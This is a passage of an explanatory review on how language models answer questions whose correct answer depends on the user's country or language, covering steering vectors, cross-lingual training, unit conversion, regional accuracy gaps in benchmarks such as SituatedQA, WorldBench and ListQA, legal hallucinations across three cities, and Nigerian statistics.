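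In free-text answers, steering can miss the intended country. When the researchers asked for a traditional dance and steered toward Turkey, the model described the dabke, which it placed in Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine. Steering toward Bangladesh produced Bharatanatyam, from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Steering also made Gemma 2 9B less accurate on general tests, by 2 to 4 points on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and by 8 to 11 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

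Vectors that represent a language instead of a country help less. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026), an entry in a competition on cultural knowledge, added such vectors to several multilingual models. The best gain was 1.5 points, and some settings made the answers worse. Veselovsky and colleagues also found that a vector made by subtracting English prompts from their translations worked less well than one made by stating the country.

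Other parts of a model also matter for local knowledge. In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons, the units that make up each layer, that contribute to cultural answers. Switching off the neurons they identified, less than 1% of the total and mostly in early and middle layers, cut scores on cultural tests by up to 30% and hardly affected scores on general language tests. Earlier layers may retrieve local facts and later ones may choose between them, which would reconcile this finding with the steering results, but neither study tested this.

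### Side effects of stating the place

Stating the country gave higher accuracy than any steering vector, but it also made the models' open-ended replies more alike. Veselovsky and colleagues gave the models 24 open-ended requests, such as a bedtime story or a recipe for a local dish, and collected 30 replies to each, with and without the country stated. They scored the replies' similarity on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Stating the country raised the average score from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B, but only from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o.

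GPT-4o, which served as the judge, also rated the replies with a stated country as more stereotyped, though more faithful to the local culture. Steered replies were less stereotyped than explicit ones in all of the five languages but French. The researchers did not ask people from the five countries to rate the texts, and they recommend such a study. Repetitive wording hardly matters to someone who asks for an emergency number, but it matters more in stories, advice and other long replies, where a user in Turkey may not want a reference to Turkish culture every time.

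### Training for transfer between languages

Developers want a model that learned a scientific fact in English to give the same fact in Korean. To achieve this, they use cross-lingual alignment, which trains the model to handle different languages more similarly. But a model that treats a Korean question exactly like its English translation loses its only clue that the user may be in Korea.

Han and colleagues, whose tuning experiments on Gemma 12B showed a small loss of local answers, score each training method on two measures. Transfer is the change in accuracy on Global MMLU, whose questions have the same answer everywhere. Localization is the change in accuracy on BLEnD, the multiple-choice test about everyday life from which they removed the country names. The table gives averages over six languages. Its last column shows BLEnD accuracy after they added a steering vector toward local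 answers at layer 28 of 48.

| Training | Global MMLU | BLEnD | BLEnD with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 58.9% | 47.6% | 55.3% |
| Translated requests and replies | 59.7% | 46.9% | 54.5% |
| Cross-lingual optimization | 60.8% | 44.3% | 51.9% |

Cross-lingual optimization trains the model to prefer a reply in the language of the request over the same reply in English, and the reverse for English requests. This training raised scores on universal questions by 1.9 points and lowered scores on local ones by 3.4. A likely reason is that every reply in the training set was a translation from English, so the model learned to give the same content in every language. The loss was 7.2 points in Arabic, with Algeria as the target country, but only 0.7 in Chinese. Arabic is the official language of many countries and so a weaker clue to any one of them, which may explain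 the larger loss, but one case cannot establish this.

Han and colleagues interpret the steering results as evidence that alignment suppresses local knowledge without fully erasing it. Steering showed that all three versions of the model held local facts they were not using. But it raised each version's score by about 7.6 points, so the gaps between them remained. The recovered facts may therefore be ones the base model was already failing to use, rather than ones lost through alignment. The researchers also say that some of the loss is irrecoverable, but this too is hard to establish with one kind of steering. A more direct test would be to ask the BLEnD questions again with the country names restored. If the aligned versions then matched the base model, alignment would have weakened only the link between language and country.

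Steering at layer 28 had almost no effect on Global MMLU, whereas Veselovsky and colleagues found that steering lowered scores on the English MMLU. Steering at layer 20 raised BLEnD accuracy by only about one point. The effect of steering evidently depends heavily on where and how researchers add the vector, and results from one model may not carry over to another.

### Recognizing an answer and producing it

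Models sometimes answer wrongly even when the question names the place. They may still recognize the right answer when they cannot produce it, so these errors do not necessarily mean that the knowledge is missing. In *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026) tested 18 open models on figures from ten mythologies, including Finnish, Egyptian and Chinese. They chose 27 roles, such as the supreme sky god, and recorded who fills each role in each tradition.

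They tested this knowledge in three ways, and the scores are averages over the 18 models:

- A simple classifier read the model's activations for a sentence that gave a figure's name and role, and identified the culture 79% of the time.
- When the model had to choose the right figure from the ten that fill the same role, it was right 67% of the time.
- When it had to supply the name itself, it was right 26% of the time.

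The researchers conclude that the models represent the cultures well but fail to put this knowledge into words. The classifier is weak evidence for that, because the sentence already contained the name and a classifier that saw only the letters of the names reached 60%. The multiple-choice result is more convincing, since guessing would score 10%, but people also find it easier to recognize a name than to recall one. A model could have learned enough about a Finnish god to pick the name from a list but not enough to recall it unaided.

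The wrong answers do not suggest one strong default either. When a model failed on all five wordings of a question, its five answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time, whereas a model that always defaulted to Zeus would have repeated itself. The tendency was clearer in the multiple-choice test, where models chose the Greek counterpart in 49% of their errors on Roman figures.

The language of the question also affected which names the models could produce. They scored 24 points higher on Greek mythology in English than in Greek, but 7 points higher on Chinese mythology in Chinese and 6 points higher on Finnish mythology in Finnish. Chelombitko and colleagues attribute this to the language most writing about each tradition is in. Counting a name as known if the model produced it in either language raised the score by 8 points over the better single language. Native speakers had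 checked few of the translated prompts, so the exact differences are uncertain.

### Facts held in one unit of measurement

A local answer sometimes requires a calculation. A model may have learned Australia's income per person in US dollars, while a user in Japan wants it in yen. The model then has to recall the dollar figure and the exchange rate, and multiply them. *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (Bui, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models on questions of this kind. The questions covered GDP per capita for 148 countries in 112 currencies, food prices by weight, and distances between cities.

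With no unit specified, the models gave GDP per capita in dollars 80% of the time and in the country's own currency 17% of the time. For food prices they always followed local practice, using pounds for the United States and kilograms elsewhere. The researchers then asked for specific units and scored the answers by their average percentage error:

Score = 100 × (1 − (1/N) Σ min(|p_i − y_i| / y_i, 1))

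Here p_i is the model's figure for question i, converted to a common unit, and y_i is the correct figure. An answer that is 24% off scores 76, and one that is off by 100% or more scores zero. The scoring uses the most favorable exchange rate of the year to keep currency swings from counting as errors.

For models with 70 billion weights or more, the average score was 75 in dollars and about 21 in other currencies. Scores were lower even when the language matched the currency. Llama 3.3 70B scored 38 points lower for Korean won than for dollars when it answered in Korean, and 57 points lower for Turkish lira when it answered in Turkish. Some of the other units are a less realistic test, because few people today would ask for the distance between two cities in ken, a traditional Japanese unit.

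These errors don't fit neatly into either kind of failure. The prompt states which unit the user wants, so the model does not have to guess, and the larger models had the knowledge they needed. When Bui and colleagues asked them for the dollar figure, the exchange rate and the conversion in separate steps, their scores for other currencies rose to almost exactly their scores for dollars. Asking for a short explanation before the answer worked equally well. Smaller models also improved, but stayed 31% below their dollar score with separate steps and 44% below it with an explanation, so they may have lacked some exchange rates or made arithmetic mistakes.

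The extra steps also produce more text, which makes answers slower and more expensive. For currencies, separate steps raised the cost of an answer by 189%, and an explanation raised it by 302%. The models started from dollars in 91% of their explanations, so people who use other currencies bear most of this cost. Many newer models work through a problem before answering, even when not asked to. This should prevent many of the errors, but the conversion still adds to the cost.

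## How far accuracy falls when the same question moves to another place

When a question states the country, a model doesn't have to infer it, but it may still answer less accurately about some countries than others. Researchers who study spatial shift measure this difference as the fall in accuracy when questions move from one region to another. The size of the fall depends heavily on which questions they ask in each region, so they need to define it carefully.

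### Defining the drop

Let s(q, c) be the probability that a model gives the right answer A(q, c) when a user in place c asks question q. The wording of q leaves out the place, which a researcher can add separately, for example with "in Nigeria". Let p_c(q) be the share of questions from place c that ask q. The model's accuracy for c is then

Acc(c) = Σ_q p_c(q) · s(q, c)

and the drop from a reference region r to a new region n is

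Drop = Acc(r) − Acc(n)

People in different places also ask different things. The drop therefore has two parts:

Drop = Σ_q [p_r(q) − p_n(q)] · s(q, r) + Σ_q p_n(q) · [s(q, r) − s(q, n)]

The sum before the plus sign is the effect of the question mix, which changes the questions people ask but keeps accuracy on each one at the reference region's level. The sum after the plus sign is the effect of place, which compares accuracy on the same questions in both regions. Statisticians call the first change covariate shift and the second outcome shift. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) use the same split in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* to explain why a model that predicts hospital readmissions might do worse at a second hospital.

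An invented example with two types of question shows how much the mix can matter.

| Question type | Share in r | Share in n | Accuracy in r | Accuracy in n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 80% | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| Unemployment rate | 20% | 60% | 40% | 30% |

Overall accuracy falls from 80% in region r to 50% in region n, a drop of 30 percentage points. But 20 of those points come from people in n asking more about unemployment, which is a harder topic everywhere. Accuracy on the same question falls by only 10 points between the two regions.

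Matched questions remove the effect of the question mix, because p_r and p_n are then the same. But not every question can be matched. For example, "Who is the king?" has an answer in Spain but not in France. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) compares performance only on the kinds of input that occur both where a model was trained and where it is used. Its example is a model trained on data from West Virginia and used in Maryland.

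The drop above is absolute, in percentage points. The relative drop divides it by accuracy in the reference region. A fall from 90% to 80% and a fall from 20% to 10% are both 10 points, but the relative drops are 11% and 50%. Some studies compare error rates instead, and the ratio between them can grow while the absolute drop shrinks. Suppose a model's accuracy improves from 60% to 95% in the reference region and from 50% to 90% in the new region. The absolute drop halves from 10 points to 5, but errors in the new region go from 1.25 times as common as in the reference region to twice as common.

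### Questions with the place names removed

The measurement goes back to *SituatedQA*, by Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi of the University of Texas at Austin. Locale-ambiguous questions were scarce in existing test sets because annotators often rejected them as unclear. Zhang and Choi made their own from Natural Questions, a collection of queries that people had typed into Google. Software looked for questions that named a place and removed the name according to its role in the sentence:

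- If the name described another word, the software deleted it. "Who was the first Canadian prime minister?" would become "Who was the first prime minister?"
- If the name followed a preposition, the preposition went too, as in "Who is the prime minister of Canada?"
- If the name was the subject, "we" replaced it. "Where does Tokyo rank among the world's largest cities?" would become "Where do we rank among the world's largest cities?"

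The software skipped questions that named several places or had three words or fewer left. Crowdworkers then judged whether the answer to each remaining question depended on the place. If it did, they checked the original place and answer and looked up answers for up to two more places. For example, new states were last created in 1959 in the United States and on 1 October 1996 in Nigeria. The finished test set has 505 combinations of a question, a place and an answer.

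Zhang and Choi counted a place as common if it appeared at least five times in their data and as rare otherwise. They tested two systems that were strong at the time, the closed-book system BART-large, which is an early language model, and the retrieval system DPR, which searched Wikipedia before answering. They named the place by adding a phrase such as "in Tokyo" to the question. They also tried fine-tuning, or further training, on questions with places attached.

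| System | Prompt | Common places | Rare places | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | No place | 9.4% | 4.6% | 4.8 |
| Closed-book | Place named | 19.2% | 9.2% | 10.0 |
| Closed-book | Place named, fine-tuned | 21.5% | 11.7% | 9.8 |
| Retrieval | No place | 9.1% | 2.9% | 6.2 |
| Retrieval | Place named | 27.5% | 22.1% | 5.4 |
| Retrieval | Place named, fine-tuned | 27.9% | 25.0% | 2.9 |

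When the question named the place, closed-book accuracy was 52% lower for rare places than for common ones, while retrieval accuracy was a fifth lower. Zhang and Choi conclude that retrieval works better for unfamiliar places. This makes sense because a retrieval system can look up facts that were rare or absent in its training data.

The test was small, however. An approximate 95% margin of error for a drop is

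1.96 · √(a_r(1 − a_r)/n_r + a_n(1 − a_n)/n_n)

where a_r and a_n are the two accuracies and n_r and n_n are the numbers of questions. With 265 questions about common places and 240 about rare ones, the closed-book drop is 10.0 points, give or take 6.0. The retrieval drop is 5.4 points, give or take 7.5, so it could be chance. The formula treats every answer as independent, although several places can share a question, and Zhang and Choi did not match the questions in the two groups one for one.

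The scores are all low, partly because the marking was strict. An answer had to match the gold answer almost exactly, so "July 5, 1945" was wrong if the gold answer was "5 July 1945". More than half of the answers involved dates or times. When Zhang and Choi answered 100 of the questions themselves, they scored 34%.

### Wrong place or missing fact

When the questions named no place, the retrieval system correctly answered 23.8% of those about the United States, 10.0% of those about India, 5.9% of those about other common places and 2.9% of those about rare ones. The 20.9-point fall from the United States to rare places mainly reflects the system's default, since it did far better on rare places when the question named them. The United States figure is based on only 42 questions, 10 of them answered correctly, and the India figure on only 20, with 2 answered correctly.

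Zhang and Choi scored every answer twice to distinguish models answering for the wrong place from models lacking the fact. The "One" score counts an answer only if it is right for the intended place. The "Any" score also accepts an answer that is right for any other place the annotators recorded for that question.

| System | Prompt | One | Any | Right only for another place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
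| Retrieval | No place | 6.1% | 22.6% | 16.5 points |
| Retrieval | Place named | 25.0% | 30.7% | 5.7 points |
| Closed-book | No place | 7.1% | 25.1% | 18.0 points |
| Closed-book | Place named | 14.5% | 22.6% | 8.1 points |

When the question named no place, nearly three-quarters of the retrieval system's valid answers were valid only somewhere else. This is partly unavoidable, because if the correct answer differs across three places, a system that always gives the same answer can be right for at most one of the three. The results for questions that named a place are more revealing, because the systems had the information they needed. The retrieval system still gave another place's answer in 5.7% of cases, and the closed-book system did so in 8.1%.

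The remaining answers, 69% for retrieval and 77% for the closed-book system with the place named, did not match the recorded answer for any place. Many are probably wrong because the system lacked the knowledge, but some will be correct answers in a different format or answers that are correct for a place no annotator listed.

### The same statistics for every country

In *WorldBench*, Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024) asked 20 language models the same questions about almost every country. The models were from 2023 and included GPT-4, Gemini and several versions of Llama 2. The 2,225 questions covered 11 World Bank statistics for about 200 countries each, including population, unemployment, carbon dioxide emissions per person and the share of women in parliament.

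Each prompt named the country, gave one worked example about Switzerland and asked for a number only. The gold answer was the average of the World Bank's figures for the latest three years. A model's figure a and the gold figure b give an error of

|a − b| / max(a, b)

The error is 0 for an exact answer and approaches 1 as the answer gets further from the true value. If a country has 10 million people, an answer of 8 million has an error of 0.2, and an answer of 100 million has an error of 0.9.

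The average error was 0.316 for North America, 0.321 for Europe and Central Asia, and 0.461 for Sub-Saharan Africa, about 1.5 times the North American figure. The average error was also higher for low-income countries (0.480) than for high-income ones (0.346). Moayeri and colleagues also published a full breakdown, in which the averages are slightly higher because it leaves out GPT-4.

| Group of countries | Mean error | Median error |
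|---|---|---|
| North America | 0.325 | 0.190 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 0.331 | 0.227 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 0.390 | 0.326 |
| South Asia | 0.425 | 0.363 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 0.429 | 0.373 |
| East Asia and the Pacific | 0.439 | 0.394 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.475 | 0.462 |
| High income | 0.356 | 0.250 |
| Upper middle income | 0.393 | 0.326 |
| Lower middle income | 0.444 | 0.405 |
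| Low income | 0.497 | 0.498 |

The World Bank's North America contains only the United States, Canada and Bermuda, and errors on Bermuda raise the region's mean well above its median. The income groups are larger and give a steadier comparison. High-income countries had the lowest error in 95% of the models, and low-income countries had the highest in 90%. The 15 countries with the largest errors were all low-income, and their errors were nearly three times as large as those of the 15 countries with the smallest errors.

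Identically worded questions can still be harder for some countries than for others. Almost everyone in a rich country has electricity, so a model that answers "100%" without knowing anything about the country will usually be right. The error measure also penalizes the same absolute error more when the true value is small. A model that overestimates emissions by 0.2 tonnes per person has an error of about 0.01 for a country that emits 15 tonnes and 0.67 for one that emits 0.1. Emissions were among the statistics with the largest regional gaps.

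The Swiss example in the prompt also affected accuracy. When Moayeri and colleagues repeated the test on the open models with an example about Mali, the error for low-income countries fell from 0.537 to 0.479, and the error for high-income countries rose from 0.382 to 0.412. The gap between them more than halved, from 0.155 to 0.067, though the researchers call it slightly reduced. Models may be using the example's number as a starting point when they don't know the answer, which helps for countries that resemble the example. The ranking of income groups stayed the same, so the example explains much of the gap in these models but not all of it.

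Cohere's Command was the only model that Moayeri and colleagues tested both with and without web search. Search lowered its average error from 0.416 to 0.231 and the difference in error between income groups from 0.15 to 0.02.

### A regional ranking from 2026

The models in those two studies are now several generations old. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested 34 newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 9,045 questions whose answers are lists. The questions come from Wikipedia tables, and most specify a time period so that the answers do not go out of date.

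One of them asks which films won the Silwerskerm Award, a South African prize, for best feature film between 2017 and 2022. The gold answer lists four films. One model also listed four, but only three of them were right. Its precision, the share of its items that are correct, is 3/4. Its recall, the share of the gold items it found, is also 3/4. The main score combines the two:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

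The score for the film question is 0.75. An LLM judge decides whether each item matches. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 did best, averaging 36.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 60.7% with extended reasoning.

The models generally scored highest on questions about South America, North America and Europe, and lowest on those about Africa and Asia. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found this pattern in every model family and at every size. The pattern broadly matches WorldBench's results, which suggests that newer models have not closed the regional gap. However, the two tests use different questions and measures, so comparing them can't show whether the gap has narrowed.

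North America accounts for 78% of the questions, nearly all of them about the United States, so the overall score is a poor measure of accuracy in other regions. Africa has about 285 questions, roughly 3% of the total. If a model's score on those questions fell by 20 points, its overall score would fall by about 0.6 points.

The regional results also depend heavily on a few countries. South Africa and Egypt account for about 240 of the African questions, while Nigeria, the continent's most populous country, has three. Brazil accounts for two-thirds of the South American questions. Each region also has its own questions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of place from the effect of the questions themselves. For example, American questions may be about college sports and South African ones about film prizes.

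Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran also warn that all the questions are in English, while much of the writing about other countries is in local languages, so they cannot say how much of the gap comes from a lack of regional knowledge and how much from the language. Language alone does not explain the ranking well, since South America scored highest of the regions outside the United States, although most of its people speak Spanish or Portuguese.

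### One legal problem in three cities

Matched questions are hard to write for law because a statute in one country often has no counterpart in another. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) addressed this with functionalism, a method from comparative law that compares how different legal systems solve the same practical problem instead of comparing their statutes.

The researchers took 100 problems from a Reddit forum for legal advice, 25 each about housing, employment, family, and crime or traffic. They rewrote each one in two or three neutral sentences and removed words that hinted at a location, such as "DMV", the American term for a vehicle licensing office. In one problem, a tenant's lease ended 45 days ago, the landlord still has the deposit, and the question is how long the landlord can keep it.

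Three models from late 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received every problem in three versions, set in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Each model had to answer the question, cite the exact provision that supported its answer and summarize that provision. Two lawyers looked up the provisions and marked the 900 summaries. On a sample that both marked, their agreement was substantial by the usual standard (Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

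A summary was accurate, a minor hallucination or a major hallucination. "No law" was a fourth label, for replies in which the model said that no written law applied. The hallucination rate is

(minor + major) / (accurate + minor + major + no law)

The table gives this rate, with major hallucinations alone in brackets.

| Model | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% (25%) | 57% (36%) | 65% (46%) |
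| GPT-4o | 43% (13%) | 58% (40%) | 55% (38%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48% (34%) | 49% (36%) | 63% (54%) |
| All three | 45% (24%) | 55% (37%) | 61% (46%) |

Major hallucinations were almost twice as common for Sydney as for Los Angeles. These rates probably overstate how often a user would get bad advice, because the lawyers graded the citation and summary instead of the answer. On the deposit question, for example, a model correctly said that a Californian landlord has 21 days, but the lawyers recorded a minor hallucination because the citation was one subsection off.

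### Testing the difference between the cities

Curran and colleagues used a chi-square test to check whether the differences could be chance. The models hallucinated 483 times in all. If place made no difference, each city would have about 161 hallucinations and 139 other replies. The actual numbers of hallucinations were 136 for Los Angeles, 164 for London and 183 for Sydney, which differ from 161 by 25, 3 and 22. The test squares these differences and divides them by the expected counts:

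χ² = (25² + 3² + 22²)/161 + (25² + 3² + 22²)/139 = 14.99

Chance alone would produce a value this large only about 6 times in 10,000. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this suggests, because the test treats three models' replies to the same problem as independent. When each model is tested separately, only Claude's difference in the overall rate is significant at the usual 5% level, but all three models' differences are significant for major hallucinations.

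Gemini gave 75 "no law" replies, a quarter of its total, and they lower its hallucination rate because they count in the total but never as hallucinations. Without them, Gemini's rate across the three cities rises from 53% to 71%, and it becomes clearly the worst of the three models instead of slightly better than Claude. The order of the cities does not change, and their rates become 50%, 61% and 68%.

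The drop also varied a great deal with the area of law.

| Area of law | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 43% | 48% | 41% |
| Family | 43% | 55% | 56% |
| Crime and traffic | 41% | 55% | 68% |
| Housing | 55% | 61% | 79% |

Answers about employment law were no worse for Sydney than for Los Angeles. Employment in Australia falls largely under a national statute, the Fair Work Act, and replies that cited it had a hallucination rate of 39%. New South Wales sets its own tenancy law, and all 32 replies that cited the state's Residential Tenancies Act contained a hallucination. A model can therefore be much less reliable on a state's law than on national law.

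Curran and colleagues suggest that models may have seen more text about Californian law because California has 39 million people and New South Wales only 8 million. Population can't fully explain the gap, because England has more people than California but London had a higher rate than Los Angeles. Californian law may also be easier to cite. Four large codes account for more than half of the citations for Los Angeles, while the top four statutes for London account for a quarter. The problems also came from a forum used mostly by Americans, which may favor an American city even after the researchers removed the American terms.

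### Repeated answers as a warning sign

Curran and colleagues asked each model every question ten times and graded the exact reply that came up most often. Replies that came up more often tended to contain fewer hallucinations. Spearman's rank correlation, which is −1 if one quantity always falls as the other rises, was −0.89 for all hallucinations and −0.94 for major ones.

These correlations look stronger than they would be for individual replies because they use the average hallucination rate of replies that appeared once in ten tries, twice in ten, and so on, and averaging hides most of the variation. The correlation was weaker for GPT-4o (−0.60) than for Claude (−0.88) or Gemini (−0.93).

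In a similar test, Moayeri and colleagues asked each question five times and compared the spread of a model's answers for a country with the error in those answers. The correlation was 0.75 for population and 0.65 for access to electricity, but between 0.3 and 0.4 for most of the other statistics. A model that keeps changing its answer is therefore more likely to be wrong, but a consistent answer can be wrong too, especially if the model keeps repeating another country's fact.

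### What can distort a measured drop

Unequal difficulty can hide a drop as well as create one. Böckling, Nosova and colleagues (2026), in *MultiGlobeQA*, tested four models on distances, directions and other spatial questions about 201 countries and territories. High-income countries have more detailed maps, which allowed the researchers to generate more of the hardest types of question for them. A plain comparison would therefore make models look worse on rich countries than they are. To correct for this, they gave every income group t the same mix of question types k:

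Acc_std(t) = Σ_k p(k) · s(k, t)

Here p(k) is the share of type k in the whole test, and s(k, t) is the accuracy on that type for group t. After this correction, and without search tools, all four models were 1.0 to 5.8 points more accurate on questions about high-income countries. The model with the smallest gap declined to answer most questions and got only about 2% right overall, so even one point is a large relative difference.

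The correction works only if questions of the same type are equally hard everywhere. *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025) tests knowledge of local times in different cities. Llama 3 70B did best on questions about African countries, possibly because few of them change their clocks in summer, which makes the local time easier to work out. If so, the result is weak evidence of how well the model knows Africa in general. The model's results showed no clear pattern by income.

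A different problem is that gold answers go out of date. If a country has elected a new president since the gold answers were written, a model that names the new one loses a point. This distorts comparisons between regions when one region's answers change more often or its data are older. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran cite an estimate that 24–64% of the time-sensitive questions in popular test sets have outdated gold answers. In WorldBench, Moayeri and colleagues found that 13 of the 20 models had their lowest error against figures for 2021, although figures for 2022 were available. Gold answers can also be incomplete. Böckling and colleagues compute theirs from map databases, so if a database lacks a town's only pharmacy, a model whose answer includes it is marked wrong. Such gaps are more likely in poorer countries, where the maps have less detail.

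Collisions, where two places share the same answer, make a drop in accuracy look smaller. A model that knows every American answer and gives it to everyone scores 100% for the United States. Elsewhere its accuracy is k, the share of questions whose local answer matches the American one, so the drop is 1 − k. If k is LocQA's expected American share for each category, the drop would be 90 points for questions about the state and the country but only 46 for law, although the model ignores location equally in both categories. LocalNewsQA avoids this problem because its paired answers always differ.

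Small samples are the easiest problem to detect if researchers publish margins of error. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) gives accuracy by continent with 95% intervals. One model, Velvet-14B, answered one of only two Arctic questions correctly, so its accuracy of 50% has an interval from 0% to 100%. It scored 66% on 341 questions about Africa and 59% on 4,288 about Europe. Those two intervals do not overlap, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference, but the questions were different and the African ones may have been easier.

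Most regional tests have too few questions to measure a modest drop in accuracy. For a model that gets about a quarter of its answers right, as the retrieval system in SituatedQA did, measuring the drop to within 5 percentage points requires about 576 questions in each region. ListQA has about half that many for all of Africa.

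## Why some local facts are missing

A model may give the wrong fertility rate for Nigeria because it never learned the right one, because it learned the figure but can't retrieve it, or because it misunderstands a question asked in Yorùbá. Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate language problems from missing knowledge in *NaijaFacts* by asking the same questions in several languages about several countries. They found that missing knowledge is the larger problem for official statistics. It is less clear why models lack these figures.

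### One hundred questions in five languages

Native speakers at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria wrote 100 questions about population and health statistics in Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, then translated them into English. Each question has versions for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States in all five languages, which makes 1,500 items per model. Every question names its country, so the model does not have to guess which country is meant.

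The Nigerian gold answers come from the country's official surveys, census documents and statistical releases. An AI research assistant looked up the figures for the other two countries in official sources, mainly Britain's Office for National Statistics, the US Census Bureau and the US National Center for Health Statistics. The Nigerian team then checked and corrected them.

Six of the eight models are large ones from American, European and Chinese developers. The other two, N-ATLaS and AfroLlama-V1, are small models adapted to Nigerian languages. Claude Opus 5 judged all the replies, including its own, and no human checked its verdicts. It accepted rounded figures but, unlike WorldBench, gave no partial credit for near misses. The table gives accuracy in each question language, averaged over the eight models.

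| Country | English | Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50.2% | 44.2% | 35.1% | 33.5% | 26.6% |
| United Kingdom | 49.2% | 44.9% | 35.2% | 34.2% | 27.5% |
| Nigeria | 20.1% | 17.5% | 15.1% | 13.2% | 11.2% |

Afolabi and colleagues call the drop in scores from English to another language the language effect, and the drop from the two richer countries to Nigeria the knowledge effect. In English, the knowledge effect is about 30 points. For Nigeria, the language effect from English to Yorùbá is 9 points, so they describe the knowledge effect as more than three times as large.

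That comparison uses Nigeria, where accuracy had the least room to fall. On British and American statistics, switching from English to Yorùbá lowers accuracy by 22 to 24 points. In relative terms, the switch lowers the score by 44% for Nigeria, 44% for the United Kingdom and 47% for the United States. Asking about Nigeria instead of the two richer countries lowers the score by about 60% in either language. Missing knowledge is still the larger problem, but by a much smaller margin.

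A simple product describes the whole table to within about one percentage point:

accuracy(ℓ, c) ≈ k(c) · r(ℓ)

Here k(c) is the models' accuracy on country c in English, and r(ℓ) is the share of that accuracy that remains in language ℓ. The share is about 0.90 for Pidgin, 0.72 for Hausa, 0.68 for Igbo and 0.55 for Yorùbá. This order mostly follows how much text is online in each language. Pidgin is the exception because it has only about 1,600 Wikipedia articles, but models can process much of it through English.

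### Strong models and adapted models

The averages hide large differences between models. The next table gives their accuracy on the Nigerian statistics.

| Model | English | Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 28% | 26% | 29% | 31% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28% | 26% | 21% | 25% | 24% |
| Grok 4.6 | 29% | 23% | 25% | 25% | 19% |
| Qwen3 | 18% | 16% | 8% | 8% | 5% |
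| Mistral Large 3 | 17% | 14% | 7% | 2% | 2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15% | 17% | 13% | 9% | 5% |
| N-ATLaS | 15% | 11% | 12% | 6% | 8% |
| AfroLlama-V1 | 11% | 7% | 6% | 0% | 5% |

No model scored above 31% in any language. With 100 questions, a score near 30% has a margin of error of about 9 points, so GPT-5.6 may have scored slightly higher in Igbo than in English by chance.

The three strongest models scored 66–79% on the British and American statistics in English. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 scored nearly as well when the questions were in Nigerian languages, while the scores of Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 fell by about 30 points. The language of the question therefore has little effect on whether the best models can recall facts they have learned, but they still lack most of the Nigerian figures.

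More capable models score higher on Nigeria, but still lower than they do on the richer countries. In English, the three leading models averaged 28% on Nigeria and the other five averaged 15%. Afolabi and colleagues' conclusion that scale does not help is therefore too strong.

Training on Nigerian languages did not supply the missing facts either. N-ATLaS was trained on about 200,000 examples each in Igbo, Hausa and Yorùbá, yet it answered only 6% of the Igbo questions correctly. Both adapted models build on the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, but the study did not test the original, so its results do not show whether adaptation helped a little or not at all.

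### Answering in English

A model might understand a question in Yorùbá and know the answer but struggle to write it in Yorùbá. To test this, the researchers kept the questions in the Nigerian languages and asked for answers in English. Average accuracy rose by 1.9 points for Yorùbá and 0.5 for Pidgin, and fell by 0.9 for Hausa and 0.2 for Igbo, so writing the answer in these languages is evidently not the main difficulty.

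Models that were asked about Nigerian facts in Yorùbá scored 9 points higher when the question itself was in English. So for some facts, the models had trouble understanding the Yorùbá question or connecting it to something learned in English. Afolabi and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that a model that fails on a Nigerian fact in Yorùbá does not know the fact.

For example, one survey question asks for the age range of the women interviewed, which was 15 to 49. All eight models answered correctly in English, seven in Pidgin, six in Hausa, five in Igbo and four in Yorùbá.

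### One survey behind most of the answers

Eighty-one of the 100 Nigerian answers come from one national household survey, the 2024 Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey. A model's score depends largely on whether it learned that survey's tables, so the test covers far fewer than 100 independent facts.

Another 11 questions are about the statistical system itself, such as what the abbreviation TFR stands for (total fertility rate). Across all models and languages, accuracy was 59.8% on these questions and 8.6% on the survey questions. The 11 questions account for more than two-fifths of the correct answers about Nigeria, so the overall scores overstate the models' accuracy on the actual figures.

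The survey's final report came out in 2025, perhaps too late for some models' training. AfroLlama-V1, for example, dates from 2024. Afolabi and colleagues argue that outdated training data cannot explain the low scores, because models did no better on questions about the 2006 census, scoring 9.2%. But only three questions draw on that census, and 9.2% is 11 correct replies out of 120. Three unusually hard questions would produce the same result. A better test would ask the same questions about an earlier edition of the survey, such as 2018's.

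### All 54 African countries

The researchers also wrote 6,689 English questions, 118 to 125 for each African country. Software took the statistics directly from the databases of the World Bank and the DHS Program, the international program behind the Nigerian survey. The researchers gave these questions only to Claude Opus 5.

| Subject | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 642 | 97.7% |
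| Culture | 689 | 95.8% |
| Official statistics | 5,358 | 26.0% |

The politics and culture questions are about prominent facts, such as leaders, capitals and landmarks. A test limited to such facts would make the model appear to know Africa very well.

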